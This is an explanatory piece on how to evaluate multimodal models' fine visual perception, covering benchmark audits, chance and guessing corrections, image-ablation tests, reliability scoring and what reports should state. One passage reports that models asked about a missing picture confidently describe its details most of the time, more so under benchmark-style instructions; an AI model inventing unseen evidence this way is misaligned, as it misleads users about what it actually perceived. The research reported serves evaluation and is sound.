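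The usual way to check a benchmark's questions is to have people answer them, but that may not be enough. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) built a Google benchmark from tasks that people find easy. They first kept 251 families of related questions for which at least three of four people had solved the original question. A further audit removed 115 of these families for faults such as ambiguous wording and wrong answers.

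An audit can introduce its own bias. Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that answers from models they evaluated informed the audit. If auditors look hardest at questions where a model's answer differs from the key, they will find more of the errors that lower that model's score than of those that raise it.

### Whether the model failed at reading

A tester can separate the steps by removing one at a time. Drawing a red ring around the target removes most of the search, and cropping the image to the target also removes the surroundings. Asking about an obvious object shows whether the model can answer in the required form.

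Errors in early steps can look like failures of later ones. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) attributes 54% of the failures on its highest-level tasks to mistakes inherited from earlier steps. *TuringSpace* (2026) sorted 380 failures of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon on interactive visual puzzles by cause. Perception errors caused 57.1% of them, and none came from an inability to click on the intended spot. On architectural drawings, however, Gemini 4 had trouble reporting positions until the prompt specified the right coordinate scale.

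The objection to this kind of check is that finding things is part of seeing. A person who can read a number plate only after someone points to it had missed it. Similarly, a model that reads circled text but overlooks the same text in a street scene has a visual limitation, though it is wrong to say that the model "cannot perceive fine detail".

### Whether the failure survives harmless changes

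Repeating a request, moving the object or slightly changing the image size can each turn a wrong answer into a right one. In an extreme case, Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models six attempts at each of four spatial questions that differed slightly but tested the same skill. The models failed one question in 78 of 108 attempts, and the other three in a combined 11 of 324. A tester who asked only the question with the most failures would have concluded that most of the models lacked the skill.

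A model that guesses is more likely to get at least one version right when more versions are tried. Answers that change between versions can also indicate a real limit on what the model can see, just as a person's answers may vary when they read the bottom row of an eye chart. A tester should therefore report the share of correct answers across all versions and compare it with chance, rather than treat one success as proof of ability.

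### How far chance can move a score

If a model answers 90% of the 191 questions in V\*Bench correctly, the usual approximation for a 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10 / 191) = 0.043

or about four percentage points either way. The result is compatible with a long-run accuracy of roughly 86% to 94% on questions of the same kind. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

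Comparing two models on the same questions requires a different calculation, because only the questions that exactly one of them gets right affect the gap between their scores. Suppose model A is right on ten questions that model B gets wrong, and B is right on four that A gets wrong. A leads by 3.1 points. If the models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time. Neither calculation accounts for variation between runs, which the tester can measure only by repeating the questions.

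Guessing adds points as well as noise. If a model knows the answer to a share s of four-option questions and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is

a = s + (1 − s) / 4, and therefore s = (4a − 1) / 3

An accuracy of 90% then corresponds to knowing 86.7% of the answers, and 40% corresponds to knowing 20%. The best model in *WorldBench* scored 64.0%, which corresponds to knowing 52%. On V\*Bench, where random answers score about 36%, an accuracy of 90% corresponds to knowing about 84%.

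The correction assumes that a model either can identify the answer or guesses at random among all the options. A model that can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, and the formula will overstate how often it can identify the answer. The formula also fails when models may decline to answer. If two models can each make out the detail in 60% of the photos, the one that guesses on the rest will score 70% and the one that declines to answer on the rest will score 60%.

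### What a high score depends on

Other premises must hold for a high score to support the claim that a model can perceive fine detail. For each premise, the table gives a check and an objection to that check.

| Premise | Check | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| The answers depend on the image | Ask the same questions without it | A model that can guess the answer may still use the image when it has one |
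| They depend on fine detail | Shrink the image, or cover the object | The outline of the covered area may reveal the object, and altered images may confuse the model |
| The model used the right evidence | Ask it to mark the evidence | It may see correctly and report the location badly |
| The model did not need help from software | Turn off zoom tools | People will use the model with its tools on |
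| The result applies to other images | Use new, private images | New images may also differ in difficulty |

*Mirage Probes* (2026) gives a precise version of the first objection, which is that nobody can tell from a model's output alone that it ignored an image it was given. Comparing its answers with and without the image provides only indirect evidence.

Correct answers can also rest on mistaken perception. Kanade and Ganu, in *Do You See Me*, found perception errors in 29% of a leading model's correct answers to a set of reasoning questions. For example, if an image shows three red cars and one blue car, a model that counts only two red cars will still answer correctly that there are more red cars than blue ones.

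### Answering with the evidence removed

Benchmarks vary greatly in how much they depend on the image. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models mainly on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a photograph. The models scored 94% to 98% with the photographs and 50% to 57%, close to chance, without them, so POPE does require the image.

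POPE seems to require very little of the image's detail, however. When the researchers deleted 75% of the visual tokens at random, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B and a small Qwen model fell by only about 3%. This is possible because large objects are likely to keep some of their tokens. An object that covers 16 tokens has a 99% chance of keeping at least one, while an object that covers a single token has a 25% chance. Lan and colleagues point out that the remaining tokens may also carry information from patches whose tokens were deleted. A high POPE score is therefore weak evidence that a model can see objects as small as those in the drone photo.

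They then removed only the object in question, using photographs for which the right answer had been "yes".

| Change to the photograph | Models still answering "yes" |
|---|---|
| None | 93–99% |
| Object's exact shape painted black | 67–94% |
| Black box over the object | 44–84% |
| Another object put in its place | 27–63% |

Painting the exact shape of a baseball glove black leaves an outline that is still evidence of a glove. The replacement test, which covered six of the models, is more convincing. A model that says "yes" in that test is probably relying on the rest of the scene, such as a baseball field.

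Offering "unknown" as an answer helped little. With no image, six of the seven models never chose it, and the seventh chose it 11% of the time.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that refer to a picture and sent them to stronger commercial models without one. On average, the models described details of the missing picture, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. Adding instructions typical of benchmark testing raised this rate to between 90% and 100% for most models.

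The researchers also ran six established benchmarks without their images or videos. Four models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, kept an average of 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. GPT-5.1 did worse on most types of question when it was told that the image was missing and asked to guess than when it was not told. Benchmark makers who use such an instruction to find questions that can be answered without the image may therefore miss some.

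The 70% to 80% includes points from guessing. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions that had four options each in this study, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. Correcting for guessing lowers the two scores to 68.0% and 30.6% and the share to 45%, which is still high for a test of vision.

Training can help a model exploit patterns in the questions much further. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers of ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. Without access to the X-rays, it outscored every leading image model in the comparison on held-out questions, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

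Their remedy is to delete every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. This removed 74% to 77% of the questions in three benchmarks and changed the ranking of the models on two of them. The method deletes too much, because three models guessing at random among four options would remove 58% of the questions even if every question needed its image. It also keeps only the questions that every model got wrong without the image. A model that falls back on the same guesses when shown the image will therefore score below chance. GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the microscopy benchmark's five-option questions, where chance is 20%.

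None of the six benchmarks tests small details in large photographs, so these percentages don't apply to V\*Bench or HR-Bench. Running the same check on V\*Bench would take only 191 text-only requests.

### Tasks that people find easy

Models also make mistakes on images they receive at full size. In *HumanSightBench*, Su, Lin and colleagues (2026) collected 2,876 short-answer questions that adults can answer by looking. Three reviewers, working independently, had to answer each question correctly within 60 seconds. The researchers rejected questions that could be answered from the text alone, then removed those that were too easy for models.

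The best of eight models, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 65.6% of the questions, even though at least one correct answer in three attempts was enough. It also had the highest counting score, 27.5% (36 of 131 questions). In a picture with 106 rings of the same colour, four models gave answers from 16 to 171 over three attempts each. In another picture, the same four models read the misspelled word "cirto" in a speech bubble as "grito", Spanish for "shout", every time.

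Image shrinking probably doesn't explain GPT-6 Astra's failures, because neither the researchers nor OpenAI's default setting resized the images. Some objects may still have had too few tokens, and a picture with over a hundred rings also gives the model a lot to process. The human reviewers could zoom in, so they and the models didn't work under the same conditions. Su and colleagues caution that a wrong answer doesn't show that perception was the cause.

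The score is also not an estimate of how often models fail in daily use, because the researchers used models to remove the easy questions. They don't name those models, so the filter may have put some of the tested models at a disadvantage.

Separate scores for each skill are more informative than the total. GPT-6 Astra scored only 1.7 points higher than Qwen-3.8-Max overall, but it led by 21.5 points on distinguishing fine visual differences and trailed by 4.7 on reading text. Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) separated skills further in *PerceptionBench*. They looked for the earliest mistake in models' answers to 42 existing benchmarks, used these mistakes to define ten perceptual skills, and wrote 3,000 questions that each test one skill. None of 16 leading models reached 60%, and models with similar totals had very different strengths.

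### Right once and right every time

Google's benchmark has 136 families of four questions each, an original and three variants with details such as names or layout changed. Of the 544 questions, 58% come with an image. Kelly and colleagues gave each model six attempts per question, without tools. Their strictest measure is the chance that four attempts at each question in a family, 16 in total, are all correct.

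If a model gets c of its six attempts at a question right, the chance that four attempts picked at random from the six are all right is C(c, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(n, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from n. For c = 5, this is 5/15, or one third. A model that makes a single mistake in a family's 24 attempts therefore has an accuracy of 96% on that family and a reliability of 33%.

The table shows results for seven of the 18 models, in percent. The last two columns give the strict measure for two groups of questions.

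| Model | One attempt | All 16 right | All 16, mathematics and symbols | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 86.9 | 96.0 | 81.7 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 85.8 | 97.5 | 77.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 83.4 | 92.5 | 73.9 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 75.2 | 51.5 |

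The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt and averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. If their mistakes were spread at random over all attempts, that average would have been about 60%, so the mistakes must be concentrated in a small number of questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

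Perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31%) and wrong counts (23%), so most of these errors involved more than failing to make out a small detail. An AI model assigned the causes from one failed answer per model and question, and a second AI model's labels gave 72%. The 73% covers all 18 models, and the two weakest produced a third of the wrong answers, so the share may differ for the best models.

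More reasoning helped little on the visual questions. Lowering Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low reduced its score by 42.4 points on the mathematical and symbolic questions but by 3.1 on the visual ones. Models did best on the mathematical and symbolic questions, while people did worst on those and best on the visual ones.

These results don't show that models see worse than people overall. The four people who answered each original question were right 90.8% of the time, below the best models' accuracy on a single attempt. They answered each question once and never saw the variants, so nobody knows how many people would get all 16 right. The researchers also chose questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the benchmark is better at exposing weaknesses than at measuring how common they are.

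A strict scoring rule can make the same ability look much worse. *PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave a model's description of an image zero points if it missed any essential fact, with about four such facts per image. A model that got each fact right 90% of the time, independently of the others, would score zero on about 34% of the images.

### What an evaluation report should state

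Most of the uncertainty in published scores comes from facts that the testers knew or could easily have recorded. A report on a high-resolution test should include at least these:

- **The image:** the size of the source file, the size of the received image, and any compression, enlargement or tiling. For small objects, it should also give the tokens per object side.
- **The model:** the exact version, the date, the resolution setting and the level of reasoning.
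- **Tools:** whether the model could crop or zoom, how many tokens it used, and its score without the tools.
- **Missing answers:** the numbers of rejected images, refusals, unreadable replies and answers cut off by a length limit, and how each affected the score. Kelly and colleagues found that refusals on 1.6% of attempts lowered Claude Opus 5.5's strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%.
- **Scoring:** the number of questions, the attempts per question, the rule for combining attempts, and the margin of error.
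- **Baselines:** the score expected from guessing, the model's score without the image, and a human score with a description of what people received and whether they could zoom.

For the test of GPT-6.1 Sol, such a report would need only a few lines besides the two accuracy figures. Vohra and Xu ran the model at a low reasoning level, without tools, and recorded one answer per question. Each figure has a margin of error of about four points.
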